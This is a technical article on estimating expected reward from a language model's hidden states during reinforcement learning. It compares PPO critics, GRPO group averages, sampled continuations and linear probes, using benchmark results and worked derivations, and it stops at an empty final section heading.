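# Estimating expected reward from a language model's hidden states during reinforcement learning

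## Value, baselines and hidden states

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes a response to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives the response a reward (for a mathematics problem, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one), and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded responses more probable. The size of the adjustment should depend on how much reward was expected, because a correct answer carries more information when the model nearly always fails the problem than when it nearly always solves it. Training algorithms therefore compare each reward with an estimate of the expected reward, and a poor estimate makes the updates noisy.

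Most systems estimate the expected reward either with a second network, often as large as the model itself, or by averaging the rewards of several responses to the same prompt. Both require a lot of computation. A newer group of methods estimates it from the model's hidden states, the vectors that the model already computes as it processes text. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that the model may already contain the information needed for this estimate. If it does, the estimate takes almost no extra computation. It can also be made for a half-written response, which an average over finished responses doesn't evaluate separately.

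### Text generation as a decision process

*Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual formal description. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The state s_t is the prompt together with all tokens written so far, also called a partial trace, and s_0 is the prompt alone. The action a_t is the next token. The model is the policy π, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. Taking an action appends the token to the state, so the current state and action determine the next state. The process stops at a special end token or at a length limit. The reward r(s_T) arrives at that point, and all earlier rewards are zero. There is no discounting, so a reward that arrives after ten thousand tokens counts in full for the first of them.

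The value of a partial trace is the average final reward if the current model continues from it many times:

V(s_t) = E[r(s_T) | s_t]

When rewards are 0 or 1, the value at a given point in a response is the probability that the model will go on to reach a correct answer. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) interpret value this way in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. Value depends on both the text and the model, so the same half-finished solution may have a value of 0.9 for a strong model and 0.1 for a weak one, and every training update shifts it a little. A solution that is correct so far can still have a low value if the hard part is yet to come. Value can also be high after a mistake if the model tends to catch its mistakes.

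Suppose a model solves a problem in 2 of 4 attempts, and this is its true success rate. The value of the prompt is then 0.5. The model starts with a good step half the time and with an error the other half. After a good first step, three in four continuations succeed, so the value rises to 0.75. After an error, one in four succeeds, so the value drops to 0.25. These two values average to 0.5 because the value before a step is the average of the values after it, weighted by how often the model takes each step.

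The change in value from one step to the next is called the temporal-difference error. It is +0.25 for the good step and −0.25 for the mistake. At the end of the response, the actual reward replaces the next value. If a response opens with the mistake and still reaches the right answer, the final change is 1 − 0.25 = +0.75. The two changes add up to +0.5, which is the reward minus the value of the prompt.

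### Why subtracting a baseline is safe

Let J be the average reward of the policy. The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change of the weights raises J fastest. Training algorithms cannot compute it exactly, so they estimate it from rollouts, which are complete responses sampled from the model. One rollout contributes

Σ_t (r(s_T) − b(s_t)) ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)

The term ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) is the direction that makes the chosen token more probable, and the bracket in front of it sets the size of the step and whether it goes along that direction or against it. The baseline is b(s_t). With b = 0, this is REINFORCE, the oldest estimator of the kind.

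Subtracting a baseline looks like tampering with the reward, but it leaves the average of the estimate unchanged as long as b does not depend on the token chosen at step t. The contribution of the baseline, averaged over the possible tokens a, is

E[b(s_t) ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)] = b(s_t) Σ_a π(a | s_t) ∇ log π(a | s_t)

= b(s_t) Σ_a ∇π(a | s_t)

= b(s_t) ∇ Σ_a π(a | s_t) = b(s_t) ∇1 = 0

The second line uses the identity π ∇ log π = ∇π. The third uses the fact that probabilities sum to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The derivation uses the condition at the start, where b moves outside the sum because it is the same for every token. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) proves a general version in which the baseline may be any function of the states and actions before a_t. A baseline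 computed from the same response being evaluated can break the condition and bias the gradient.

The baseline changes the variance of the gradient estimate but not its average. In the example, suppose a single weight θ controls how often the model takes the good first step, and both openings are currently equally likely. Raising θ makes the good step more likely, so ∇ log π is +0.5 when the model takes it and −0.5 when it makes the error. The true gradient is 0.125, which is also the average of the one-rollout estimate for this step with any of the baselines below. Without a baseline, the estimate's variance is about 0.109. A baseline of 0.5 reduces it to about 0.047, while a baseline of 2, far above any possible reward, increases it to about 0.61.

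The standard baseline is the value V(s_t), which Schulman and colleagues say gives almost the lowest variance. The exact minimum comes from a baseline that weights each reward by the squared length of its gradient term, so Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) slightly overstate the case in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* when they call the value the variance-minimizing choice. With b = V, the bracket estimates the advantage, which is how much better the chosen token is than the policy's average behaviour at that point. Because appending a token is deterministic and rewards come only at the end, a token's true advantage is V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), the temporal-difference error measured with true values. The true advantage of the good first step is therefore +0.25.

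### Critics and group averages

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) for simulated robots and Atari games. PPO takes its values from a critic, a network trained with a squared-error loss to predict value from the state. PPO also limits each update. It tracks the ratio between a token's new and old probability, and once that ratio has left a band such as 0.8 to 1.2 in the direction the advantage favours, the objective gives no incentive to move it further. For a language model, the critic supplies a separate value at every token, which is as fine-grained as a baseline can be. However, the critic is usually another model of comparable size to the policy, which adds a matching burden of memory and computation, as *DeepSeekMath* (2024) notes. It is also hard to train a critic that is accurate at all the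 earlier tokens when the single reward comes at the last one, and measurements on partial traces have found its accuracy to be poor.

PPO usually turns these values into advantages by generalized advantage estimation, the subject of the 2015 paper by Schulman and colleagues. Writing δ_t for the temporal-difference error at step t, the estimate is

Â_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

where λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the sum collapses to the final reward minus V(s_t). Errors in the value estimates then cannot bias the gradient, but all the luck of the rest of the response enters the estimate. At λ = 0 only the next change in value counts, which is much less noisy and only as trustworthy as the values themselves. In the response that opens with an error and recovers, the error receives −0.25 at λ = 0 and +0.5 at λ = 1. Over many rollouts the second figure also averages out to −0.25,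 since three in four such openings fail. The accuracy of value estimates on partial traces therefore matters most to methods that want the quieter estimate.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, does not use a critic. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Every token of a response receives the result as its advantage. For rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so every token of a correct response receives +1 and every token of a wrong one receives −1. The mean includes the response's own reward. Before the division, this multiplies the average gradient by (G − 1)/G for a group of G responses, without changing its direction. Omitting the critic saves memory, but GRPO requires more sampling, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64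 responses per question. Under a fixed budget, sampling more responses per prompt leaves room for fewer prompts in the batch.

*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps GRPO's advantage but changes other parts of the training. It widens the upper side of PPO's clipping band from 0.2 to 0.28 and leaves the lower side at 0.2, so that the probabilities of unlikely tokens can increase more. It averages the loss over tokens rather than responses, softens the penalty for responses that run too long, and drops the term that keeps the policy close to its starting point. It also discards prompts whose responses are all correct or all incorrect, because every reward then equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. On a 32-billion-parameter model, these changes together raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition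 from 30% with plain GRPO to 50%, with 16 responses per prompt. Several of the hidden-state methods use DAPO as their main baseline.

### Two different quantities to estimate

A group average estimates only V(s_0), the value of the prompt. As the response proceeds, the value of the partial trace can differ from V(s_0). For each part of a response in the running example, the table compares the credit from a group average of 0.5 (before dividing by the standard deviation) with the credit from changes in true value. The table treats everything after the first step as a single second step.

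| Response | Group average: first step | Group average: rest | Change in value: first step | Change in value: rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good step, correct answer | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Good step, wrong answer | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| Error, correct answer | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.25 | +0.75 |
| Error, wrong answer | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

In the third row, the group average reinforces the error as strongly as the recovery from it. Mishra and colleagues call this a credit assignment failure, because GRPO distinguishes good responses from bad ones but not good tokens from bad ones within a response. The prompt-level value is still a legitimate baseline at every token, since it doesn't depend on the model's choices, and averaged over enough rollouts the error gets negative credit. But the credit is noisy, so this averaging takes more samples.

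Methods based on hidden states also differ in which value they estimate. Choi and colleagues predict the prompt-level value, even though their predictor also uses generated reasoning. Chen and colleagues estimate the value of partial traces. Xu and colleagues train their predictor on states throughout the response but test it mainly on the prompt. An estimator can do well on one task and badly on the other, because knowing that a problem is hard is enough for a fair prompt-level estimate but not for judging whether the last step helped. Error figures for the two tasks are therefore not comparable.

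### Hidden states as a record of the partial trace

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, also called blocks. Each layer first applies attention, which brings in information from other token positions, and then a small feed-forward network (an MLP), which works on each position by itself. Both add their output to the vector already there. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) writes the computation, for the vector x_i at position i, as

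x̃_i = x_i + Attn(x_1, …, x_i)

x_i (at the next layer) = x̃_i + MLP(x̃_i)

A hidden state is the vector a language model computes for one token position at one layer. Each layer only adds to this vector, so the hidden state is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) takes the term from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). After the last layer, an output head converts the vector into a probability for each possible next token. "Middle layers" are those near half the model's depth, around the 16th layer of 32.

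The list inside Attn stops at x_i because attention in these models is causal, meaning that each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. Attention is also the only operation that moves information between positions, as *Sightline* (2026) points out, except in hybrid models, where state-space layers do so too. In a model that writes from left to right, those layers also run only forwards. So the hidden state at position t depends only on the tokens up to t. In the running example, the hidden state at the end of the first step is identical whether the response goes on to succeed or fail.

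This makes the hidden state a natural stand-in for the partial trace s_t. It also satisfies the condition on baselines, because a number computed from the hidden state at t cannot depend on the token the model chooses next, provided the formula was fitted without using this response's reward.

A hidden state is computed from the partial trace but need not record all of it. At the last layer, the state at the current position must contain whatever the model needs to predict the next token, because the output head has no other input. At lower layers, the state may lack information that later layers can still retrieve from earlier positions. Next-token training also doesn't explicitly require the model to estimate reward. Chen and colleagues argue that partial traces with similar meanings should end up with similar hidden states, and that similar states should have similar values. They base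 this on an analogy with other systems that learn useful representations by predicting missing content. Xu and colleagues point to an idealized result in reinforcement learning in which the logarithm of the best policy's token probabilities is proportional to the difference between the value after a token and the value before it. They rightly offer this as motivation rather than proof, since the result relates the policy to differences in value but doesn't determine the absolute level of value. Experiments are needed to establish whether hidden states contain value, and how precisely.

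### Probes

The usual instrument for finding out is a probe, a small model trained to predict some quantity from hidden states while the language model's own weights stay as they are. The simplest is linear. It multiplies each coordinate of the hidden state h_t by a learned weight and adds a constant:

V̂(s_t) = w · h_t + c

A linear probe on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has 4,097 parameters, while a critic the size of the policy has billions. Choi and colleagues use linear regression because it takes little enough compute to refit at every training step. Xu and colleagues use a two-layer perceptron, which can also capture nonlinear relationships. Chen and colleagues compare the hidden states of different responses directly, without fitting a predictor, and average the rewards of responses whose hidden states are close together.

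A probe can decode a quantity from the hidden states even if the model doesn't use that quantity. This is a serious problem for interpretability research, but it hardly matters for a baseline, which only has to be accurate. Changes during training matter more. Each update alters both the hidden states and the values the probe has to predict, so a probe fitted before training gradually becomes outdated unless the training loop keeps refitting it.

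## How accurately critics, group averages and sampling estimate value

A probe should be compared with the estimators that training systems already use. The best established is the PPO critic, which also estimates value from hidden states. Developers usually build one by copying a language model and replacing its output head with a linear layer, which turns the last-layer hidden state at each position into a single number. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) calls this a discriminative critic. Its formula, w · h_t + c, is the same as a linear probe's. But training a critic changes every layer of the copied network as well as w and c, so the critic can develop hidden states that suit value prediction, while a probe uses the hidden states the policy already computes. Measurements on partial traces suggest that adapting the hidden states in this way adds little accuracy.

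### How a critic learns

A critic learns by regression. For each token of each rollout, the training program computes a target R_t and adjusts the critic's weights φ to reduce the squared error:

L(φ) = E[(V_φ(s_t) − R_t)²], where R_t = V_φ(s_t) + Â_t

The target is the critic's current estimate plus the advantage from generalized advantage estimation. The program treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. For a response with n tokens still to come and a single reward r at the end, the target works out as

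R_t = (1 − λ)[V(s_{t+1}) + λV(s_{t+2}) + … + λ^{n−2}V(s_{t+n−1})] + λ^{n−1}r

At λ = 1, the bracket drops out and the target is the final reward. Each target is then a noisy 0 or 1, but the critic minimizes squared error by predicting the average of the targets, which is the value. When λ is below 1, the critic learns partly from its own later predictions, including their errors.

At λ = 0.95, a common default, the final reward has a weight of about 0.6% in the critic's target 100 tokens before the end of the response, and practically none 1,000 tokens before it. The critic therefore needs many updates before its estimates early in the response reflect the reward. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trace the default to simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards accumulate throughout an episode and their sum is very noisy. For a language model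 with one final reward, they recommend training the critic at λ = 1.

Critics do well in many of those older settings. *Learning Without Critics?* (De Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO with several critic-free variants on five classical control tasks. PPO did clearly better on all of them except CartPole, a short pole-balancing task. PPO also used different discounting and shorter stretches of experience per update, so the critic may not account for the whole lead. Still, the result suggests that the trouble with critics is specific to language models rather than common to all learned baselines.

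### The State Value Estimation Benchmark

Chen and colleagues built the State Value Estimation Benchmark (SVEB) to measure how accurate value estimates are partway through a response. They had a fixed language model answer a set of problems and cut its responses at random points to get partial traces. They then sampled 20 independent continuations of each trace from the same model and averaged the rewards to get a Monte Carlo reference value. An estimator's score is its mean absolute error (MAE) against these reference values.

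The benchmark has five domains: mathematics problems whose solutions involve many intermediate numbers, general mathematics, science, general question answering, and Python programming. The first domain has about 1,000 problems and 5,000 partial traces. Chen and colleagues kept only problems with solution accuracy between 0.1 and 0.8. This excludes problems whose outcome is nearly certain, on which a group average would do well at every point of the response. The errors are therefore probably larger than on an unfiltered set, but closer to those on the prompts that GRPO can learn from.

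The main results are for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters:

| Estimator (MAE, lower is better) | Number | Math | Science | General | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group average of 40 rollouts | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.202 | 0.157 |
| PPO critic, after training on the same data | 0.159 | 0.187 | 0.198 | 0.185 | 0.144 |
| 1 sampled continuation | 0.223 | 0.235 | 0.272 | 0.283 | 0.162 |
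| 2 sampled continuations | 0.133 | 0.160 | 0.188 | 0.139 | 0.113 |
| 3 sampled continuations | 0.111 | 0.121 | 0.134 | 0.114 | 0.083 |

The group average differs from the value of a partial trace by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the earlier example of a problem with a success rate of 0.5, the difference would be 0.25 after the first step. Most of this error would remain with any number of rollouts, because the value of the partial trace has moved away from the prompt's value. With 40 rollouts, the average is already within about 0.08 of the prompt's value.

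Three continuations from the trace itself estimate value much more accurately than 40 rollouts from the prompt. But a training system that needs these estimates throughout a response has to generate a lot more text. Sampling three continuations at each of 33 points, with half the response still to write on average, means generating as much text as about 50 complete responses. Hista, the hidden-state method from the same paper, comes close to the accuracy of two continuations without generating any more text.

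Chen and colleagues also tested a critic, initialized from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on data it had not trained on, as in the first pass through a training set. In the number domain, its error was 0.169 at λ = 0.95 and 0.161 at λ = 1, compared with 0.164 for the group average. After the critic trained on the same data, its errors fell to 0.158 and 0.152. On science problems, its error was 0.220 on new data and 0.198 on data it had seen, compared with 0.215 for the group average. The critic therefore had no measurable advantage over the group average on new data and a small advantage on data it had seen.

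### Noise in the benchmark

The reference values are themselves estimates, each the average of 20 rewards of 0 or 1. Such an average has a standard deviation of √(V(1 − V)/20), which is 0.11 when the true value V is 0.5. Even an estimator that always gave the exact value would have an MAE of about 0.088 on traces where V is 0.5 and about 0.051 where V is 0.1 or 0.9. Its MAE would be zero only where the outcome is certain.

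The effect of this noise depends on how many traces are still undecided, which can be roughly inferred from the error of a single continuation. If that continuation is independent of the reference, its expected error is 2V(1 − V). With an error of 0.223 in the number domain, V(1 − V) averages about 0.11, and a perfect estimator would still have an error of roughly 0.06. The same calculation gives 0.05 to 0.07 across the five domains. The squares of independent errors approximately add, so this noise contributes little to large errors. For example, the group average's 0.175 corresponds to a true error of about 0.16. The noise matters more for the best estimators, and it makes the gaps between them look smaller than they are.

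The benchmark's description doesn't specify whether the one, two or three continuations are among the 20 used to compute the reference value. If they are, each estimate is compared partly with itself, and the errors are too low by roughly 5%, 10% and 14% respectively. Correcting for this would still leave three continuations as the most accurate estimator in the table, but Hista would compare even more favourably with two continuations.

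The published figures can't settle this question, because they contain larger irregularities. In the general domain, a second continuation cuts the error from 0.283 to 0.139, leaving 49% of it. With rewards of 0 or 1, at least 56% should remain on average, whether or not the samples overlap. With another model, Qwen3-4B-Base, the error on programming rises from 0.052 with one continuation to 0.058 with two, although a second continuation cannot raise the expected error. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 from the sampling rows are therefore weak evidence.

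Whether the group average is more accurate than one continuation also depends on the model. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the average is more accurate in every domain. With Qwen3-8B-Base, one continuation is more accurate than the average of 40 rollouts in every domain, and in the number domain its error is 0.062 against 0.144. One continuation can be this accurate only if the outcomes of most partial traces are nearly certain. By the formula above, they are about as certain as those of traces with a value of 0.03 or 0.97. The prompt's average is a poor guide to the value of such traces, so a method that could recognize them could improve on it considerably.

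### Critics that follow the group average

Overall error doesn't show what kind of mistake a critic makes, so Chen and colleagues subtracted the group average from the critic's prediction for each trace. The differences clustered tightly around zero in all five domains, and the researchers conclude that critics in PPO degenerate toward the group average. Such a critic gives every token of a response nearly the same credit, as GRPO does.

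The squared-error loss helps explain this. If a critic cannot distinguish a promising partial trace from a failing one, its best prediction for both is the average reward on that problem. That prediction alone removes much of the error.

The experiment shows less clearly how far critics fall short of what they could do. The critic evaluated on its own training data had already seen the final rewards, so part of its small lead may come from memorization. The critic tested on new data had the same error as the group average, which is a fairly good result because the group average used 40 rollouts of each problem and the critic did not have those rollouts. The policy was frozen in both cases, so the critic did not have to track a changing model. The models were also small, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters.

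In a larger test, Shan and colleagues froze an 8-billion-parameter policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, and trained critics of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to predict its values. The test set had 14,190 partial traces from 1,024 mathematics problems, and they estimated the reference value for each trace from 16 continuations. They tuned the learning rate and the amount of training data for each critic size and repeated every run with 10 random seeds. Larger critics were not reliably more accurate, and at every size the error varied sharply with the seed. In a comparison using problems from the same source, the ordinary critic had a mean squared error of 0.067, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.26. Noise in the reference values accounts for at most 0.016 of the squared error.

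They also tested whether critics could pick the best of several candidate segments for the same prompt, estimating each segment's true value from 32 continuations. A critic that predicted only the group average would do no better than chance. The ordinary critic chose the best of two candidates 60% of the time (against 50% by chance), the best of four 39% of the time (against 25%), and the best of eight 20% of the time (against 12.5%). So it had learned a little about how segments differ in value within a problem.

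Shan and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why larger critics fail. An ordinary critic reads a partial trace in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. Computing the values of some artificial decision problems takes a long chain of sequential steps, which a single pass is widely believed to be unable to perform, however wide the network is. A model that writes out intermediate reasoning does not have this limit. If the argument applied to ordinary reasoning problems, the same limit would apply to probes, which read hidden states from the same kind of single pass. But the argument relies on problems constructed to be hard, so it gives little evidence of how much sequential computation is needed to judge a half-finished algebra solution. The flat scaling results are compatible with the theory, but weak training signals could also produce them.

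### Improving the critic

The smallest change is to keep the ordinary critic but train it better. Yuan and colleagues studied a failure in which PPO made a model's responses shorter and less accurate soon after training began. They traced it partly to the critic's starting weights, which developers often take from a reward model. A reward model learns to score finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores, so when it is used as a critic, its predicted values rise as the response gets longer, even if the chance of success stays the same. Each rise counts as a positive temporal-difference error. More of these errors follow early tokens than late ones, so early tokens receive larger advantages and the policy learns to stop sooner.

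Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), a method from Yuan and colleagues, trains the critic before the policy starts to change. A fixed policy generates responses, and the critic learns to predict their final rewards at λ = 1 until its error levels off. During the main training, the critic stays at λ = 1, while the policy's advantages can use a lower λ, such as 0.95. On AIME competition problems, these changes raised accuracy from 5.6% with ordinary PPO to 49.0%. Yuan and colleagues argue that using values trained with a different λ adds no bias. This is true for the value subtracted at the current token, but when the policy's λ is below 1, the advantage also includes later values, and errors in those still bias the gradient.

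VC-PPO uses as much computation per update as PPO, plus the computation needed to train the critic initially. Shan and colleagues estimate that this initial training took 14% of VC-PPO's total computation in their experiments. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) added seven techniques to PPO, intended to improve value learning and exploration. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the resulting system outperformed both GRPO and DAPO on AIME 2024. This is good evidence that PPO with a critic can compete on long reasoning problems, but weaker evidence that the critic's values are accurate, because the seven techniques changed more than the critic.

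Shan and colleagues built a generative critic that keeps the language model's output head. It reasons in words about the partial trace and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10, which the program converts to a value between 0 and 1. The prompt includes the policy's size and recent average reward, because the critic has to judge what this particular model will do next. The critic first learns to imitate reasoning written by GPT-5, then trains by reinforcement learning with the reward 1 − (r − v)², where v is its prediction and r is the actual outcome. The trained 8-billion-parameter critic reached a mean squared error of 0.051, compared with 0.129 for GPT-5 given the same prompt, which suggests that a stronger model can't judge a weaker one's chances well until it has learned how often the weaker one fails.

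The generative critic was more accurate than the ordinary critic at every size, and it improved as it grew. It picked the best of eight candidates 33% of the time, compared with 20% for the ordinary critic. Its squared error was 20% lower than the ordinary critic's on problems like those in training and about 50% lower on the unfamiliar problems of AIME 2024. The larger advantage on unfamiliar problems could help during training, when the policy's responses drift away from those the critic first learned from.

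Such a critic is slow because it writes about 300 tokens for every segment of about 120 tokens in the response. Shan and colleagues report that each update takes 2.1 times as much computation as PPO and 3.8 times as much as GRPO. A policy trained with this critic averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 50.4% with VC-PPO and 50.2% with GRPO. Two further VC-PPO runs scored 50.9% and 51.2%, which reduces the lead to 0.7 points over the best run. This improvement is modest given the large gain in the critic's accuracy, and it is uncertain because the generative method was run only once.

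### Sampling at a few chosen steps

Sampling continuations avoids the critic's training problems. It estimates the current policy's expected reward directly, and its errors shrink predictably as the number of samples grows. VinePPO samples continuations at every reasoning step. Shan and colleagues estimate that it uses 4.3 times as much compute as PPO with only four continuations per step.

*ProbePO* (Hu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reduces computation by sampling from only a few partial traces. Its "probes" are sampled continuations, not probes on hidden states. For each prompt, the policy writes eight responses. The method then finds boundaries between reasoning steps and ranks them by the model's uncertainty about the next token shortly after each boundary. It selects at most five boundaries across the eight responses and samples eight continuations from each, for at most 40 per prompt.

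The average of eight rewards has a standard error of up to 0.18, which is large compared with the changes in value that the method is looking for. ProbePO therefore pulls each measurement toward the group average:

V̂ = (8 × measured average + 4 × group average) / 12

If the true value is 0.75 and the group average is 0.5, this lowers the typical error from about 0.15 to 0.13. The adjustment increases the error when the outcome is already settled. If a trace always leads to a correct answer, the eight continuations correctly give its value as 1, but the formula changes it to 0.83. Even so, removing the adjustment in an ablation with Qwen3-4B-Base lowered average accuracy on six benchmarks by 1.2 points.

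The program then uses the changes between successive estimates to shift credit among the segments of a response, but keeps the average advantage per token the same as in GRPO. Measurement errors can therefore assign credit to the wrong segments, but they cannot make a response's positive average advantage negative.

Across three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, ProbePO raised average accuracy over GRPO by 1.7 to 2.9 points. When both methods had the same training time on Qwen3-4B-Base, ProbePO was still 2 points ahead despite its additional sampling. On a 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 19.3% against VinePPO's 17.3% and took 231 GPU-hours instead of 944. VinePPO generated about 27,000 extra continuations per update in that comparison, while ProbePO generated at most 2,560.

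Hu and colleagues use an uncertainty score to choose the steps at which to take measurements. The score had a rank correlation of only 0.27 with direct measurements of how much the next token affects the expected reward. It still appears to be useful, since choosing the steps at random lowered average accuracy by 1.3 points.

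## Fitting a probe that predicts reward from a partial trace

To fit a probe, a developer samples rollouts from the policy, stores the hidden state at chosen positions, and labels each one. The developer then trains a linear model or a small network to predict the labels and tests it on held-out prompts. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the labels and designing the test.

### From rollouts to a test set

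The rollouts should come from the model whose expected reward the probe will estimate, under the length limit that will apply in use. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, saw the effect of this limit on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. With a limit of 224 new tokens, 60.6% of the model's answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the scoring program could read were correct. Under the shorter limit, a probe largely learns to predict whether the response will finish in time.

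A probe that reads the hidden state at the final-answer line is often checking an answer already stated, because many responses give their conclusion well before that line. On a set of logic questions, Kirin found that 56% of readable answers had already given the correct conclusion by then. Reading at that line is fine for a baseline, since the value is close to 0 or 1 by that point, but a good score there doesn't show that the probe can forecast the outcome of unfinished reasoning.

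Responses to the same prompt must all go in the training set or all in the test set. Otherwise the probe can score well on the test set by memorizing which training problems the model tends to solve. Kirin reports that this kind of error inflated the results of an earlier paper on the same model.

### Three labels

The simplest label is the final reward of the rollout that the partial trace came from:

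y_t = r(s_T)

Every position in the response gets the same label, which requires no further generation but can be badly wrong for an individual trace. For example, a response that opens with an error and then recovers is labeled 1 at every position, including just after the error.

The second label is the average reward of K fresh continuations from the partial trace:

y_t = (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_K) / K

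The State Value Estimation Benchmark obtains its reference values this way. When a label averages the rewards of 16 continuations, its standard deviation is at most 0.125, compared with up to 0.5 for a single reward. Xu and colleagues sample continuations at paragraph boundaries to train a probe that predicts how much each paragraph changed the value. They keep only paragraphs where the measured change exceeds 0.3.

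Fresh continuations also need the right length limit. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gave every continuation 1,024 tokens of reasoning, regardless of where in the response it started. For Ministral-3 3B, a small reasoning model, success rates rose sharply partway through some responses, which looked like breakthroughs. When Bulut raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, the model could solve the same problems when continuing from only the first 16 tokens of the response. The sharp rises marked the point where the rest of the solution began to fit within the limit. Each continuation should get exactly as many tokens as the original response had left at that point, so that the success rate measures value as reinforcement learning defines it.

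The third label is the temporal-difference target, which is the probe's own estimate one step later:

y_t = V̂(s_{t+1}) before the end of the response, and y_T = r(s_T) at the end

This is the critic's target from the previous section with λ = 0, so it also passes on errors in later estimates and needs many updates before early estimates reflect the reward.

Xu and colleagues train their main probe by minimizing the sum of squared temporal-difference errors. They argue that this makes the estimates consistent from step to step, whereas a probe trained directly on the final reward can rely on fixed features of the question. The running example suggests otherwise, because a probe with a constant output gets the same expected loss as one that outputs the true values. In that example, the prompt's value is 0.5, and the first step changes it to 0.75 or 0.25. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has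 a squared error of 0 at the first step and 0.25 at the end. A probe that outputs the true values has an expected squared error of 0.0625 at the first step and 0.1875 at the end, which also adds up to 0.25.

A probe that predicts the true values always ties with one that uses only the prompt because, without discounting, successive changes in true value are uncorrelated, so their expected squares add up to the variance of the reward. Minimizing the loss literally gives neither probe. In the example, the minimum lies halfway between them, at 0.625 after the good step and 0.375 after the error. The usual remedy, also used in training critics, is to treat the later estimate as a constant when computing the gradient, which makes the true values the solution. Regression on the final reward doesn't need this remedy because the true values already have the lower loss. After the first step, their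 expected squared error is 0.1875, compared with 0.25 for a constant 0.5.

### Why one noisy label per trace is enough

A single reward of 0 or 1 is a poor estimate of a value of 0.7, yet a probe trained on such rewards can learn to output 0.7. Suppose the true value of a partial trace is p, so the reward is 1 with probability p. The expected squared error of a prediction v is

E[(v − r)²] = (v − p)² + p(1 − p)

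The second term is the noise in the reward, which the prediction cannot change. The first is smallest at v = p. The other common loss, cross-entropy, has the expected value

−p log v − (1 − p) log(1 − v)

Its derivative, −p/v + (1 − p)/(1 − v), is zero only at v = p. Both losses are therefore smallest when the probe predicts the conditional mean, the average reward given the trace. The argument for squared error also holds for rewards other than 0 and 1, with p as the mean reward. Absolute error would not work, because its minimum is at the median, which is generally 0 or 1 when every reward is 0 or 1.

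The policy almost never produces the same long trace twice, so the probe can't average labels over repeats of a single trace. Instead, it averages across traces with similar hidden states, because it must fit all of them with one formula. As a rule of thumb from linear regression, label noise adds about d × p(1 − p)/n to the squared error of a probe with d parameters and n independent labels. With 4,097 parameters and p near 0.5, a linear probe needs about 100,000 labels to reduce this term to 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.1. If the developer first compresses the hidden state to 128 numbers, about 3,200 labels are enough. Both Kirin and Bulut compress hidden states with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the stored vectors vary most.

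This calculation requires independent labels. A 1,000-token response has 1,000 hidden states but only one reward, so the number of rollouts matters more than the number of stored hidden states.

This also affects the choice between the first two labels. Sixteen continuations from one partial trace give an accurate label for that trace, while sixteen separate rollouts provide the same number of rewards but cover more varied traces and label every position they pass through. Separate rollouts are usually the better use of computation for training, and a reinforcement learning run generates them anyway. Fresh continuations are more useful for testing, where the researcher needs to know the value of each trace.

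### When the hidden state leaves something out

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Knowing When to Quit* that training on final rewards recovers the true value at every unfinished trace the policy can produce. The proof assumes realizability, meaning that the probe can represent the true value function. This requires the hidden state to contain everything in the trace that affects the chance of success, and the probe to be able to compute that chance from it. A larger probe can help only with the second requirement. The first is not guaranteed, since a single hidden state need not record the whole trace.

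If the hidden state omits something relevant, even a perfectly flexible probe with unlimited data learns only

E[r(s_T) | h_t] = E[V(s_t) | h_t]

The best possible prediction from the hidden state h_t is the average value of all the traces that share it. The remaining squared error is the variance of the true value among those traces. In the running example, suppose the hidden state after the first step is the same whether or not the step was an error. The best possible prediction is then 0.5 in both cases, although the true values are 0.75 and 0.25.

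Such a probe is perfectly calibrated, because half of the traces it rates at 0.5 succeed. A calibration test would therefore not detect the problem. The probe is safe to use as a baseline subtracted from the final reward, and it works as well there as an exact group average. In an advantage estimate with λ = 0, however, it gives the first step zero credit whether the step was good or bad, so the policy learns nothing about that choice.

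Davidov and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited when hidden states lack the necessary information, but conclude from their experiments that this limitation is not severe in practice.

### Accuracy before the response is complete

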